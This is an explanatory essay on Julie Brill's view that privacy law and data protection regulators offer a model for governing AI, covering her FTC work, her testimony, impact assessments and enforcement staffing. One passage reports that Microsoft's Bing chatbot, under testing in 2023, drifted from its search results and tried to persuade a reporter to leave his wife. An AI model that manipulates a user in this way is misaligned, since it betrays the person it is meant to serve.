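# Julie Brill on privacy law and privacy regulators as a model for AI governance

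## Julie Brill's career and the argument from privacy law

Julie Brill is an American lawyer who served as a commissioner of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection and competition. She was later Microsoft's chief privacy officer. In speeches, testimony and interviews over more than a decade, she has argued that companies using personal data should have legal duties and that regulators should have the staff to enforce them. She has linked both ideas to algorithms and, more recently, to artificial intelligence.

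Privacy law could serve as a model for governing AI, as could the laws for approving medicines and supervising banks. The appeal of privacy law is partly practical, since well over a hundred countries have a privacy law, most of those have an agency to enforce it, and large companies employ full-time compliance staff. It is harder to say whether those laws and agencies cover the things people fear from AI, and Brill's statements leave part of that question open.

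### Career

Brill worked on consumer protection in the Vermont attorney general's office until 2008, then served as deputy attorney general for consumer protection and competition in North Carolina until 2010. In 1991, she and her staff in Vermont found that a credit reporting company had wrongly recorded tax liens (government claims for unpaid tax) against hundreds of the state's residents. The discovery led to a settlement with the credit reporting industry. Brill testified in Congress, which in 1996 revised the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 (FCRA), the US law on credit reports and their use in decisions about people. Later complaints about algorithms often describe the same problem, in which a lender relies on a database containing an error that the borrower cannot see.

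President Obama then nominated Brill to the FTC, where she served from April 2010 to March 2016. Much of her work there concerned data brokers, companies that compile and sell profiles of people who have usually never dealt with them. She started a project called "Reclaim Your Name" to make their trade more visible, and backed a browser setting that would tell websites not to track a user. In 2015 she gave a speech on algorithms.

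After about a year as a partner at the law firm Hogan Lovells, Brill moved to Microsoft in 2017 to run privacy and regulatory affairs, reporting to its president, Brad Smith. She led the company's adoption of the EU's new privacy law and in 2019 testified to the Senate on companies' duties. She retired at the end of July 2025, planning to open a consultancy in September with Microsoft as its first client, as Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft’s Departing Privacy Chief Calls for Regulator Outreach* (2025) reported. The firm, Brill Strategies, was to advise on regulation, geopolitics and "AI adoption and digital transformation", as Brill put it in a post reported by GeekWire.

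The Future of Privacy Forum (2025), a Washington non-profit that works on data protection, later gave Brill a lifetime achievement award and made her a senior fellow. The Berkman Klein Center, Harvard's internet research institute, lists her as an affiliate and as an expert in residence at Harvard Law School. She also sits on the board of Ethyca, a privacy software company. In March 2026, she became a national advisor to Manatt, Phelps & Phillips, a law and consulting firm, according to Consulting Magazine's *Manatt Hires Former FTC Commissioner Julie Brill* (2026).

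### Brill's interests in the question

Several of these roles give Brill a stake in how governments regulate AI. The clearest case is Ethyca, which sells tools for governing data in privacy and AI work. Laws that require companies to track and document their data create demand for its product, and as a director, Brill has a duty to act in the company's interest. Ethyca writes in its profile of her, *Julie Brill*, that her leadership "strengthens the company's position" with organizations that are building privacy and AI governance programs. Manatt and Brill Strategies earn fees by guiding clients through regulation, so complicated rules bring them work whether or not the rules are good.

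Microsoft's interest in AI regulation is mixed. AI developers usually gain from lighter regulation, but Microsoft had already paid for a large privacy compliance operation, so AI rules on the same pattern would probably cost it less than they would cost a small rival starting from nothing. (This is an inference from the company's position. Neither Brill nor Microsoft has declared such a motive.) Brill's tie to Microsoft continued after she left her job there, because the company became the consultancy's first client.

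The privacy profession also has an interest in Brill's argument. From 2021 to 2025 she sat on the board of the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), which sells training and certification to privacy professionals. The association had 80,000 members when it set up a center for AI governance, with Brill among the advisers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft, Google Join AI Advisory Board to Prep Oversight Teams*. If companies treat AI governance as an extension of privacy work, the association's members gain jobs and standing.

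None of this shows that the argument is wrong. Brill was already pressing for accountability in algorithms as a commissioner in 2015, before Hogan Lovells, Microsoft or Ethyca paid her, which counts against the idea that her view came from clients' interests. Those interests may still have influenced what she has emphasized since. Her government posts gave her no comparable commercial stake, though her experience as an enforcer may well have inclined her to favor enforcement.

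### Privacy law in brief

Personal data is information about an identified or identifiable person. A record without a name still counts if someone could work out who it describes, as with a phone's location history that ends at the same house every night.

The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since May 2018 and covers nearly all organizations, whatever their business. An organization needs a legal ground, such as consent or a contract, before it uses personal data. It must collect only the data it needs and tell people how it uses that data, and people can ask to see and correct what it holds about them. The UK kept a close copy of the law after leaving the EU. Chatham House's *Who Gains from Artificial Intelligence* is the transcript of a 2023 panel in London that included Brill. On that panel, the British regulator Stephen Almond described data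 protection law as a set of principles meant to carry over to new technologies.

The United States has no federal law of that breadth. It has separate statutes for particular sectors and groups, such as the FCRA for credit reports and others for medical records and children's data online, and a growing number of state laws. For much of the rest, the FTC relies on its general power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads consumers in a way that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes them substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh.

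These tests leave gaps. In August 2026 the FTC asked for comment on a draft policy about companies that use personal data to set individual prices. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that the agency had no power to ban the practice in all circumstances but that companies that hide it may be breaking the law (Novak, 2026, *Trump's FTC Wants You to Call Surveillance Pricing 'Personalized Pricing'*). Under the GDPR, a company must justify its use of the data whether or not it hides the practice. Ferguson has also read the unfairness test narrowly. In 2024 he dissented from a settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake consumer reviews, objecting to penalizing a developer because other people might misuse a general-purpose tool (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*).

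A data protection authority is a public body that enforces a country's privacy law. It investigates complaints, publishes guidance, orders companies to change or stop what they are doing, and in Europe can impose large fines. Almond works for the British one, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). In 2022 the ICO fined the company Clearview AI £7.5 million for collecting people's pictures from the web and social media to build a facial recognition database, and ordered it to delete the data of UK residents. Clearview contested the ICO's jurisdiction in the British tribunals. The FTC does similar work in the US without being a dedicated privacy agency. Almond pointed to its case against the company formerly known as WeightWatchers, which had to destroy improperly obtained children's health data and the algorithms built with it.

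An impact assessment documents the risks that a planned use of data or AI poses to people and the measures that reduce them. The GDPR requires one before any use of personal data that is likely to put people at high risk. It must describe the planned use and explain why the organization needs the data. If the risk remains high despite the safeguards, the organization must consult the data protection authority before it begins. Companies also write such assessments voluntarily. At Chatham House, Brill said that Microsoft did so for AI applications and the large models underlying them, following an internal standard. These voluntary assessments may be just as thorough, but a company can drop a requirement that exists only in its own policy.

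### The argument in four premises

The case for privacy law as a model can be reconstructed from statements Brill made in different years and for different employers. This section paraphrases those statements.

1. AI systems that make or shape decisions about people run on personal data.
2. Privacy law already makes those who use personal data answerable for what they do with it.
3. Privacy regulators have experience that bears on AI.
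4. Some risks of AI fall outside privacy law and need further rules.

If all four hold, governments have reason to start with the duties and agencies they already have, then add AI-specific rules for whatever those don't cover. AI-specific rules are duties that apply to an AI system or model whether or not it uses personal data.

The claim about personal data is strongest for automated decisions, which are decisions about a person that an algorithm makes or strongly shapes. A lender's model cannot score an applicant without facts about the applicant, and Clearview's product consisted of people's faces. When Brill joined Manatt, she said that "every company is a data company" now. The claim fits chatbots less well, as one of her own examples shows. In February 2023 Microsoft gave a limited group of outside testers a version of its Bing search engine with a chat function. Kevin Roose, a *New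 York Times* reporter, questioned it for two hours, partly about its "shadow self". Its replies were supposed to be based on search results but stopped being so, and at one point it tried to persuade Roose to leave his wife. Brill told the Chatham House audience that the company had prepared for misinformation and bias but not for this: "We missed that one." The problem was not misuse of Roose's personal data, and Microsoft's response, which was to limit conversations to about six queries, was not a privacy remedy.

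At Chatham House, Almond gave the clearest support for the premise that companies are answerable, saying that regulators mostly deal with how a technology is used rather than with the technology itself, so much existing law should still work. Brill, speaking for Microsoft, called for regulation of AI and gave privacy by design (building protection into a product from the start) and data minimization (collecting no more than the task requires) as examples of suitable guardrails. Her 2019 Senate testimony had discussed company duties at more length. The premise is truer of Europe than of the United States, where Brill was a regulator. An American company may not be answerable if no sector or state law covers its data and the FTC cannot show deception or unfairness.

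The premise that privacy regulators have useful experience rests most on inference. The Clearview and WeightWatchers cases partly support it, because in both an agency used rules about data to act against an AI product or an algorithm. But when an audience member asked the panel to describe the ideal regulator, Almond did not claim that role for privacy agencies. Almond said that in medicine people may want an official to approve a system before anyone uses it, whereas privacy regulators apply general, risk-based rules. Brill praised that answer. She wanted to combine the safety methods of drug and financial regulators with a published standard that auditors could use to check a company's conduct. In the 2025 Bloomberg Law interview she also stressed how much regulators still need to learn from companies about the technology. Her position is therefore compatible with a large role for privacy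 regulators but does not give them sole authority over AI.

The need for further rules is the point closest to Brill's own words. She spoke of "additional guardrails specifically for AI" as well as the guardrails known from privacy. She joined the two with an "or" and did not say how much to rely on each. She also recalled that Microsoft had called for regulation of facial recognition four or five years earlier.

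Carly Kind, then director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body concerned with the social effects of AI, raised a broader objection on the same panel. She argued that how AI changes medicine or schooling is a question about a whole system, which no company can answer alone, and that some of the trade-offs should be decided politically. Brill said that Microsoft agreed but could not set aside its own responsibility while governments worked out their approach. Kind was objecting to self-regulation, but her point also applies to privacy law. An impact assessment covers one organization's planned use of data, so no single assessment would show the medical profession slowly losing the habit of reading research for itself. How well privacy law serves as a model for AI governance depends on how much of the harm from AI comes from the handling of data about identifiable people.

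### The public record

Chatham House held the discussion on 27 February 2023 in partnership with Microsoft and Sidley Austin, according to the law firm's notice of the event, *The State of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Brill was thus speaking as a Microsoft executive at an event that Microsoft helped to run, and her "we" in the Chatham House transcript is best read as the company's position.

Her conference appearances are harder to use. Her IAPP profile, *Julie Brill*, lists nine entries as a speaker and four as a moderator.

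| Year | Event | Session | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Global Privacy Summit | Policy and Progress | Moderator |
| 2022 | Europe Data Protection Congress | The New EU-US Data Privacy Framework | Speaker |
| 2023 | AI Governance Global | Closing General Session | Speaker |
| 2023 | AI Governance Global | No title given | Speaker |
| 2023 | Europe Data Protection Congress | Data & Public Safety | Moderator |
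| 2024 | Global Privacy Summit | Regulators' Agenda | Moderator |
| 2024 | AI Governance Global | Global Approaches to AI Safety | Moderator |
| 2025 | Global Privacy Summit | Grappling with Digital Geopolitics | Speaker |
| 2025 | Global Privacy Summit | Privacy on the Ground | Speaker |
| 2025 | Navigate | Navigate Digital Risk Index | Speaker |
| 2025 | Seoul KnowledgeNet | Call to Action for Privacy, AI and Digital Responsibility Professionals | Speaker |
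| 2025 | Privacy. Security. Risk. | Big Tech Behind the Scenes | Speaker |
| 2025 | Privacy. Security. Risk. | Closing General Session | Speaker |

The 2023 AI Governance Global conference, held in Boston that November, was the IAPP's first on AI governance, according to Castic and Ruehr's *Takeaways from the IAPP AI Governance Global Conference*. Brill moderated the 2024 session on AI safety, but a moderator mostly asks other people questions, so the session's title doesn't show what she thinks about AI safety.

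The last entry in the table is a keynote conversation between Brill and J. Trevor Hughes, the IAPP's president, in San Diego on 31 October 2025. IAPP's *Closing General Session* (2025) announced it as a reflection on Brill's career, covering topics including responsible AI, data sovereignty, privacy, digital safety and government access to data. No transcript or written report appears to be public, so the keynote provides no evidence of her views. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Tips From Big Tech Leaders on Navigating Global Privacy Regulations* covers the same conference, but it draws on three former technology company leaders, so it seems to be about the panel Brill joined the day before rather than the keynote.

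On 10 February 2026, Brill was due to speak at Harvard on how privacy laws and company practices "can help govern AI", according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Data Privacy and the Future of AI Governance* (2026). The organizer wrote that phrase before the talk.

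## Transparency, fairness and accountability duties for companies

As a regulator, Brill gave her fullest statement on algorithms in a talk at New York University in February 2015, *Scalable Approaches to Transparency and Accountability in Decisionmaking Algorithms*. She mainly argued that the data fed into an algorithm and the results that come out can matter more to consumers than the algorithm itself. Similarly, most duties in privacy law concern what data an organization collects and how it uses that data. In 2019, when she was at Microsoft, Brill gave the Senate a list of such duties.

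### The 2015 speech

Brill placed decisions about consumers on a spectrum, with advertising at one end. Companies profile people and use the profiles to choose which ads each person sees. Even this can cost people money, because someone who sees ads for high-interest payday loans, but none for a bank's cheaper products, may borrow on worse terms than they could have had. The FTC could act against unfair or deceptive marketing, but Brill said that US law generally did not cover the data behind the ads or the algorithms' results.

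The other end covered decisions about who gets credit, insurance, a job or a home, and at what price. Congress had regulated some of these since 1970. Credit bureaus had built large files on consumers during the 1950s and 1960s, and lawmakers worried that lenders would rely on old, incomplete or wrong data. The FCRA therefore lets people see, dispute and correct their credit reports. It also limits the purposes for which bureaus can sell the reports, and requires companies to tell people when a report leads to an adverse decision, such as a refused loan.

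These protections depend on where the data comes from. An insurer that uses credit scores to price car policies gets its data from a credit bureau, so the FCRA applies. Brill asked her audience to imagine an insurer that instead has drivers install a sensor to monitor how they drive, and charges more to those who refuse. Because this insurer collects the data on its own behalf, the FCRA's access and accuracy rules no longer apply, although the premium matters just as much to the driver. Brill expected this gap to grow as connected devices became cheaper and more common. She also described a gap in how the FCRA covers data brokers' "risk mitigation" services, which help companies judge whether a customer is who they claim to be or whether a purchase is likely to be fraudulent. Many of the scores these services produce fell outside the law too.

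Insurers' use of credit scores had already led Congress to order an FTC study in 2003. The study took nearly four years. Brill thought it valuable but said the approach "doesn't scale," because no federal agency had the capacity to examine every score this way.

She proposed dividing the work instead. Consumers should be able to tell data brokers not to use their information for marketing, and to correct information used in weightier decisions, ideally through a central website. Companies should check whether their own data analysis has unfair, unethical or discriminatory effects. For example, a firm trying to separate "good" customers from "troublesome" ones might end up sorting people by race. Technologists should build the access tools and help detect practices that disadvantage particular groups. The FTC would bring cases and encourage good practice. Brill also wanted legislation, but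 thought companies could do more without waiting for it. That December, she acknowledged that making algorithms transparent to the public was hard and again asked firms to look for harmful effects internally, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Algorithmic transparency* (2016).

### What the insurance study found

Brill told the New York audience that credit scores used in car insurance had not served as a proxy for characteristics such as race or sex. A score acts as a proxy for race if it predicts claims only because it indicates a customer's race. The FTC's *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007) supports part of her summary.

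To test for a proxy effect, the FTC predicted the cost of customers' claims with and without credit scores. Adding the scores raised the average predicted cost by 10% for African Americans and 4.2% for Hispanics. The FTC then added race, ethnicity and neighborhood income to the statistical model, so that the scores could no longer stand in for them. The increases shrank only a little, to 8.9% and 3.5%. The FTC attributed the difference, 1.1 percentage points for African Americans and 0.7 for Hispanics, to the scores acting as a proxy.

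Brill was roughly right about race, since the effect was small but not zero. The study gives no support for what she said about sex. The FTC did not try to measure effects by sex, because insurers in most of the country could already use a customer's sex directly when setting premiums.

Her summary also left out a larger effect. In the data, 26% of African Americans fell into the lowest-scoring tenth of customers, and only 3% into the highest-scoring tenth. When it announced the study, the FTC (2007) concluded that the scores probably led African Americans and Hispanics to pay relatively more for car insurance. It tried and failed to build a model that predicted claims as well with smaller differences between the groups. Brill had mentioned unequal effects on different groups as one of the concerns behind the study, but the proxy finding is narrower, because a score can predict claims accurately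 within every racial group and still leave one group paying more on average.

The federal agency's four-year study produced useful numbers but no agreement about whether credit scoring in insurance was fair. The study itself was also disputed at the time. Its data came from five insurers with 27% of the market, according to the trade news site insideARM. Commissioner Pamela Jones Harbour cast the only vote against the report, saying she distrusted the integrity of the data. Consumer and civil rights groups called the report "biased insurance industry propaganda" and wanted Congress to ban credit scoring in insurance, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Consumer and Civil Rights Groups Reject Federal Report on Insurance Credit Scoring* (2007).

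### The company duties in the 2019 testimony

On 4 December 2019, Brill asked the Senate Commerce Committee for a comprehensive federal privacy law, presenting her proposals as Microsoft's views. *Written Testimony of Julie Brill* (2019) mentions AI only as an emerging technology that would raise further privacy questions, so applying the proposed duties to AI is an inference from the text.

Some duties would give individuals more information and control. Companies would have to tell people, briefly and at a useful moment, what personal data they collect and how they use and share it. People could see, correct or delete their data, or move it to another provider. Data brokers would have to register with the federal regulator, because most consumers don't know these companies exist.

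The other duties would apply even if no customer made a request. A company would collect only the data reasonably necessary for its purpose, keep it secure and guard against unlawful discrimination. It would also review its internal systems, document those reviews and show them to a regulator on request. The riskier the planned use, the greater the company's responsibility. Together these duties amount to an accountability program, meaning the internal rules, staff, records and reviews a company uses to ensure, and be able to show, that it uses data properly. Brill also called for a well-funded regulator that could issue rules.

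A law of this kind would close most of the gap that the car sensor creates, because its duties would cover personal data whether the insurer bought it or collected it. A driver could look up the trips used to set a premium, correct any that someone else drove, and take a good driving record to a rival insurer. If the insurer collected a full history of the car's location, it would have to explain why it needed one.

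The testimony did not propose an equivalent of the FCRA notice that tells people when a report has counted against them, so a driver might not know there was anything to look up. The duty on discrimination was also narrower than what Brill had urged in 2015, when she asked companies to look for "unfair, unethical, or discriminatory" effects. The testimony covered only discrimination that federal or state law already forbids. Legislators may well need the narrower wording, because a company can't easily comply with a legal duty to avoid whatever is unethical. But a company whose sensor raised premiums for one ethnic group, as the credit scores probably did, would break the duty only if another law already prohibited that result.

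### Impact assessments for the car insurer

The documented assessments in Brill's testimony resemble the GDPR's impact assessments. Article 35 of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) requires an assessment for high-risk uses, particularly those involving new technology. An EU insurer that monitored drivers continuously and priced their policies accordingly would probably have to write one. Thomas Helbing's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (Article 35 GDPR)*, a lawyer's guide, divides the required contents into a description, an analysis of necessity and proportionality, an analysis of risks, and the measures to reduce them.

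The insurer's description would list what the sensor records, such as speed, braking, time of day and perhaps location. It would explain how a model turns the readings into a score and how the score changes the premium. The insurer would also have to show why it needs each kind of data. It might find that distance and hard braking predict claims nearly as well as location history, or that the device could calculate the score inside the car and send only the result.

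The risk analysis covers harm to drivers rather than to the company. Location data could reveal visits to a clinic. A nurse on night shifts might pay more for driving at three in the morning, although the hospital sets the hours. Two people who share a car might get one blended score. The insurer should also ask whether the score raises premiums for particular ethnic groups, though it would be hard to tell from its own records. The FTC had to obtain race and ethnicity data from the Social Security Administration to run its tests in 2007.

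The insurer's measures might include no longer collecting location, letting drivers challenge a recorded trip and capping the surcharge for drivers who refuse the sensor. The data protection authority could fine the insurer for skipping the assessment or doing it badly.

The AI Act separately requires organizations to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they deploy certain high-risk AI systems, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*. Among insurers, the requirement covers those that use AI to assess risk and set prices for life and health policies, the law firm Freshfields explains. The car insurer would therefore probably not need one, but a health insurer that priced policies using readings from a fitness band would. The EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems until at least December 2027.

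The notes in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA)* list six things the assessment must contain. The health insurer would have to describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups it is likely to affect, and the specific harms they face. It would also have to explain how humans will oversee the system and what it will do if the harms occur. A careful company might cover all of this under the GDPR anyway, but the AI Act makes each item compulsory. The insurer could not leave out wheelchair users, for example, whose step counts would distort their scores. It would also need to decide in advance who could overrule a score and how it would correct wrong premiums.

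The two assessments overlap, as the lawmakers expected. *Article 27* requires the EU's AI Office to write a template that lets organizations reuse the relevant parts of their GDPR assessment. A company with a working privacy program would therefore already have done some of the work, which supports Brill's case for building on privacy law. The parts about human oversight and what to do when a system causes harm would need more new work.

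### Privacy duties in Microsoft's AI products

Microsoft lists Brill as the author of two blog posts that applied privacy duties to its generative AI products. The first, *Enhancing trust and protecting privacy in the AI era* (December 2023), was mainly about Copilot, the company's AI assistant. Brill wrote that Copilot tells people when they are dealing with AI and links to the sources behind its answers. Users could see, manage and delete their personal data and stored conversations through an online dashboard. She also wrote that every organization offering AI should make sure that consumers can "meaningfully exercise their data subject rights". The post thus kept notice, access and deletion from the 2019 list, but did not mention correcting data or moving it to another provider.

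In the second post, Microsoft (2024) made seven commitments to businesses and public bodies that bought its AI services. It would not use a customer's data without permission to train foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind products such as Copilot), and OpenAI would not receive the data. Employees using Copilot would see only the files they already had permission to open.

These commitments protect the organization that buys the service, which is not always the person the data describes. If the car insurer analyzed its sensor data with Microsoft's AI, the commitments would keep that data out of Microsoft's foundation models, but they would not give the driver a way to see or challenge the resulting score. The insurer would still be responsible for providing one, under whatever law applied to it. Neither post mentioned the impact assessments Brill had described at Chatham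 House.

Brill told Bloomberg Law in June 2025 that chief privacy officers would either lead their companies' AI efforts or "have a key role because of the data governance that's required." She expected them to share the work with others, as she had at Microsoft with its chief responsible AI officer and engineering leaders.

Some evidence suggests that this was already happening. Tech Brew's *Big Tech execs to advise on ‘upskilling’ for AI governance* (2023) reported that J. Trevor Hughes of the IAPP said a survey of its members had found that AI governance was assigned to the privacy leader in more than half of cases. The IAPP's members have a stake in that result. Hughes also said that bias, fairness and testing for discrimination had not traditionally been part of their work. The insurer would need expertise in these areas to find out whether its sensor treats some groups worse than others.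 Castic and Ruehr reported after the IAPP's 2023 conference that business teams owned or shared AI governance at many companies.

### Whether individual control can work at AI's scale

Many of the rights that Brill proposed require people to look after their own data. In *Rethinking Privacy in the AI Era*, the Stanford researchers King and Meinhardt (2024) argue that AI makes this unrealistic, quoting the law professor Woodrow Hartzog, who wrote that "control does not scale." They point out that people already deal with more data-collecting companies than they can track, and that some AI developers gather data from the web without telling anyone. AI systems can also draw conclusions about people whose data was never used to train them. Some of the resulting harms fall on whole groups, and no member of the group can prevent them by deleting a personal record.

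Even the driver with the sensor, who deals with only one company, has little control. If the insurer's model has learned from thousands of other drivers that night driving is associated with more claims, the nurse can't change that by correcting or deleting her own data. Refusing the sensor may not help either, because once most careful drivers have accepted it, the insurer may treat refusal as a sign of risk.

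Brill's own testimony fits the objection. She said that more than 10 million Americans, about 3% of the population, had used Microsoft's privacy dashboard. Not everyone has a Microsoft account, and some people may be content with the default settings, but it seems likely that most customers never used the controls.

Brill did not rely on individual control alone. In 2015 she said of transparency that "consumers cannot do this themselves", and in 2019 she complained that existing privacy tools were too complex and placed unreasonable burdens on people. The duties she proposed for companies, to limit collection and assess risks, don't depend on customers doing anything.

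King and Meinhardt also have doubts about those duties. They note that regulators will struggle to enforce data minimization except in extreme cases, because nobody has agreed how much data is too much. Still, they regard the existing principles as a necessary baseline, to which they would add a rule that companies collect data only from people who opt in, closer regulation of where AI developers get their data, and intermediaries that exercise people's rights for them. These proposals extend privacy law rather than replace it, so they disagree with Brill mostly about how far the law must go.

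### Whether assessments become paperwork

If agencies can't study every score and individuals can't manage their dealings with every company, companies have to do much of the checking themselves. But a company has reasons to approve its own product, so the assessment may become a form that staff fill in after managers have decided to launch.

Under Brill's 2019 proposal, a regulator would see a company's assessment only if it asked. Under the GDPR, the company itself judges whether the remaining risk is high enough to require consulting the authority. The car insurer could call the remaining risk moderate and go ahead without consulting the authority. It would also have little to check its judgment against. Castic and Ruehr found no consensus among regulators about how to assess or reduce the risks of AI. They reported that impact assessments were a common part of companies' AI programs,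 but not whether any assessment had stopped or changed a product.

Even a sincere assessment can fail, as the Bing chatbot's conversation with Roose showed. Microsoft failed to foresee the problem, but a written assessment would still have reassured a regulator.

Assessments do give regulators a written record to check. If the insurer wrote that it had stopped collecting location data, an investigator could check that claim against the data the sensor sends. Records of the company's own tests might also spare an agency some of the work that kept the FTC busy for nearly four years. Companies have some reason to take assessments seriously, since Castic and Ruehr reported that many regulators were prioritizing cases in which a company had not properly assessed an AI system's risks.

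How much this helps depends on whether regulators can test what companies tell them. Bloomberg Law asked Ashkan Soltani, a former FTC chief technologist, about Brill's advice that companies explain their technology to regulators. He agreed that regulators need to understand it, but warned that relying on industry for the information "risks skewing our understanding". He also noted that many agencies now employ their own technical experts. In the insurer's case, such experts could obtain the raw sensor data and test the pricing model themselves.

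## Privacy regulators as overseers of AI

The records Brill wanted companies to keep would be of little use unless a regulator had the staff and powers to check them. In her written testimony for Microsoft in 2019, Brill asked Congress to empower "a strong central regulator, such as the FTC", and give it enough money and technical skill to write and enforce rules across many industries. State attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, would enforce the same federal law.

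### The regulator Brill proposed

In answers to questions published in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Examining Legislative Proposals to Protect Consumer Data Privacy* (2019), Brill said she wanted the FTC to be the only federal privacy regulator and to be able to fine a company for a first violation. At the time, the FTC could usually fine a company only for breaking an earlier order or one of a few specific laws and rules.

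She also wanted the FTC to be able to write rules for every part of a new privacy law. Roger Wicker, the committee's chairman, pointed out that the FTC's chairman had recently asked Congress for targeted rather than broad rulemaking power. Brill took this to mean that the FTC's chairman did not want power to make rules on every subject. She said a privacy law would leave a lot to settle, such as which firms count as data brokers. When asked whether the regulator should fund itself, Brill said Congress should fund it, since critics had faulted state attorneys general for using the money they recovered to fund their own offices. She did support a fund to compensate victims.

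Brill said little about algorithms at the hearing. When Senator John Thune asked whether people should have more information and choice about the algorithms that select what they see online, she called this "a very important issue" and offered to discuss it further, but did not say what the law should require. She was more definite about facial recognition, for which Microsoft wanted a specific law requiring consent in appropriate circumstances. The hearing shows what kind of privacy regulator Brill wanted, but the idea that the same regulator should oversee AI is an inference. She did tell the senators that AI's opportunities depended on collecting and analyzing data at an unprecedented scale.

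### How many people the FTC would need

Brill told the senators that the FTC needed 500 people working on privacy and that she had heard it had 40 to 60. AdExchanger's *Notes From The Senate*, a trade press account of the hearing, gave the same range for privacy and security staff, compared with 500 people at Britain's ICO and about 100 at the Irish authority. In written answers after the hearing, Brill gave higher figures for both European agencies and used the low end of the range for the FTC.

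| Country | Privacy staff, as Brill counted them in 2019 | Residents per employee |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 180 | 28,000 |
| United Kingdom | 700 | 93,000 |
| Spain | 180 | 274,000 |
| France | 195 | 345,000 |
| Italy | 125 | 498,000 |
| United States | 40 | 8,250,000 |

She also raised her request from 500 people to "about 500 additional people". Even then, the FTC would have had one privacy employee for roughly every 610,000 Americans, fewer per person than in Italy.

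The comparison somewhat exaggerates the American shortage. It compares whole European agencies with one part of the FTC, and the ICO also handles freedom of information disputes. Ireland's authority supervises many American technology companies for the entire EU because their European headquarters are in Ireland. An agency's workload also doesn't grow in proportion to population, since a credit-scoring model that scores 300 million people takes about as long to examine as one that scores 10 million. Still, these differences don't come close to explaining the size of the gap.

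Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting chair of the FTC who was representing a coalition that included telecommunications companies, thought that growing from 60 people to 500 would be "a bit of a challenge". The whole agency had about 1,100 employees and a budget of around $300 million for both consumer protection and competition, so Brill's written request would have enlarged it by almost half. Ohlhausen added that while she was in charge, much of the agency's spending had gone to outside experts for trials. AI cases would probably need even more of them, given how long the FTC's insurance study took.

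### A separate agency or a right to sue

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group in Washington, disagreed that the FTC mainly needed more people. It wrote to the committee that the agency had failed to use the resources and powers it had, and that its problems "are not lack of budget or staff." The FTC had left its chief technologist post empty, and more than 26,000 complaints about Facebook were pending. In 2011 EPIC had thought the FTC could be an effective privacy agency, but by 2019 it wanted Congress to create a dedicated data protection agency like those in most other advanced economies.

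EPIC was right that extra staff do not help if an agency's leaders won't bring cases. But it also complained that the FTC didn't fine companies for violating privacy, which was partly because of the law that Brill's proposal would have changed. A new agency would have only one job, so its leaders could not neglect privacy in favor of mergers. But they could still be timid, and the agency would have to hire and train its staff from scratch.

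Laura Moy, a law professor at Georgetown University, doubted that any agency could enforce privacy law alone. She told the senators that the FTC had brought only 31 cases in more than 20 years under the law on children's online privacy. California's attorney general, despite a large staff, could manage three or four privacy cases a year. In *Statement of Laura Moy*, Moy (2019) offered as a model a bill that would let individuals enforce their privacy rights in court. She also thought a separate agency was worth considering, depending on how strong and clear its powers were.

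Ohlhausen saw no extra benefit to consumers from private lawsuits if the FTC had better tools and every state's attorney general could also enforce the law. Brill took a middle position. She said that individuals should be able to obtain an injunction, a court order to stop a violation, but she did not support wider claims for damages, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Supports Narrow Consumer Right to Sue in Privacy Bill* (2019). She also wanted companies to have an internal appeals process for refused requests to see, correct or delete data. She worried most that small and medium-sized businesses, many of them Microsoft customers, would face large damages before they had learned what a new law required.

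Under Brill's approach, a driver whose car insurer set the premium using trips that someone else drove could ask a court to make the insurer correct the record. The driver could recover the overpaid premiums only if the FTC or a state attorney general took up the case. The driver might also struggle to find a lawyer, because lawyers who work for a share of the damages earn nothing from an injunction unless the law makes the losing company pay their fees.

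A right to sue for damages would fix that problem, but it would not help people who don't know that an algorithm has harmed them. Moy described an experiment in which researchers placed job advertisements on Facebook without choosing an audience by race or sex. Facebook's algorithms showed the lumber industry jobs to an audience that was 90% men and the supermarket cashier jobs to one that was 85% women. A woman who never saw the lumber advertisement would have no reason to call a lawyer. Finding a pattern like this requires testing the system on many people, so people would still need a regulator with technical staff even if everyone could sue. Moy also wanted companies to run such tests themselves.

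### Where regulators get their technical knowledge

By June 2025, Brill thought regulators had become better at keeping up with technology. She told Bloomberg Law that when she was at the FTC, it had seemed a year or two behind what companies were working on. She estimated that the FTC and its counterparts abroad had since narrowed the gap to between six months and a year, but warned that a lot now happened in that time. She urged chief privacy officers to explain their companies' technology to regulators, because "it's very hard to make rules or write guidance or investigate cases" without understanding it. In her view, companies would always know their own products best, even if regulators hired technologists.

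Her estimate of the gap is an impression rather than a measurement, but a company plausibly knows things about an unreleased AI model that no outsider can. However, explaining a product to a regulator also gives the company a chance to influence what the regulator does. In the same article, Ian Barlow, a lawyer and former FTC official, advised companies that wanted to shape the FTC's agenda to explain their technology before the agency had "determined a course of action".

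Ashkan Soltani, who had worked at the FTC and run California's privacy agency, warned about relying on industry out of the same concern. He argued that an agency's own technologists can look beyond "a few powerful firms with the means to lobby".

Brill and Soltani agree more than the exchange suggests. Brill had asked Congress for more technologists in 2019, and Soltani accepted that regulators need to understand what companies are building. They differ over how far a regulator should trust what a company tells it. Independent experts can test a product once it is on the market, but before then they need access to the company's records, and regulators need not wait for the company to offer it. The FTC can order firms to answer questions for a study without accusing them of anything. It used this power to examine investments and partnerships between cloud computing companies and AI developers,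 and its staff reported on them in January 2025.

### How the EU divides AI oversight

European privacy regulators already oversee a good deal of AI, because the GDPR applies whenever an AI system uses personal data. In March 2023 the Italian authority, the smallest of the European agencies in Brill's table, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy for about a month while it made changes. A small agency can act against a large AI company if the law gives it strong powers, though it may need many more people to judge whether the company's changes are good enough.

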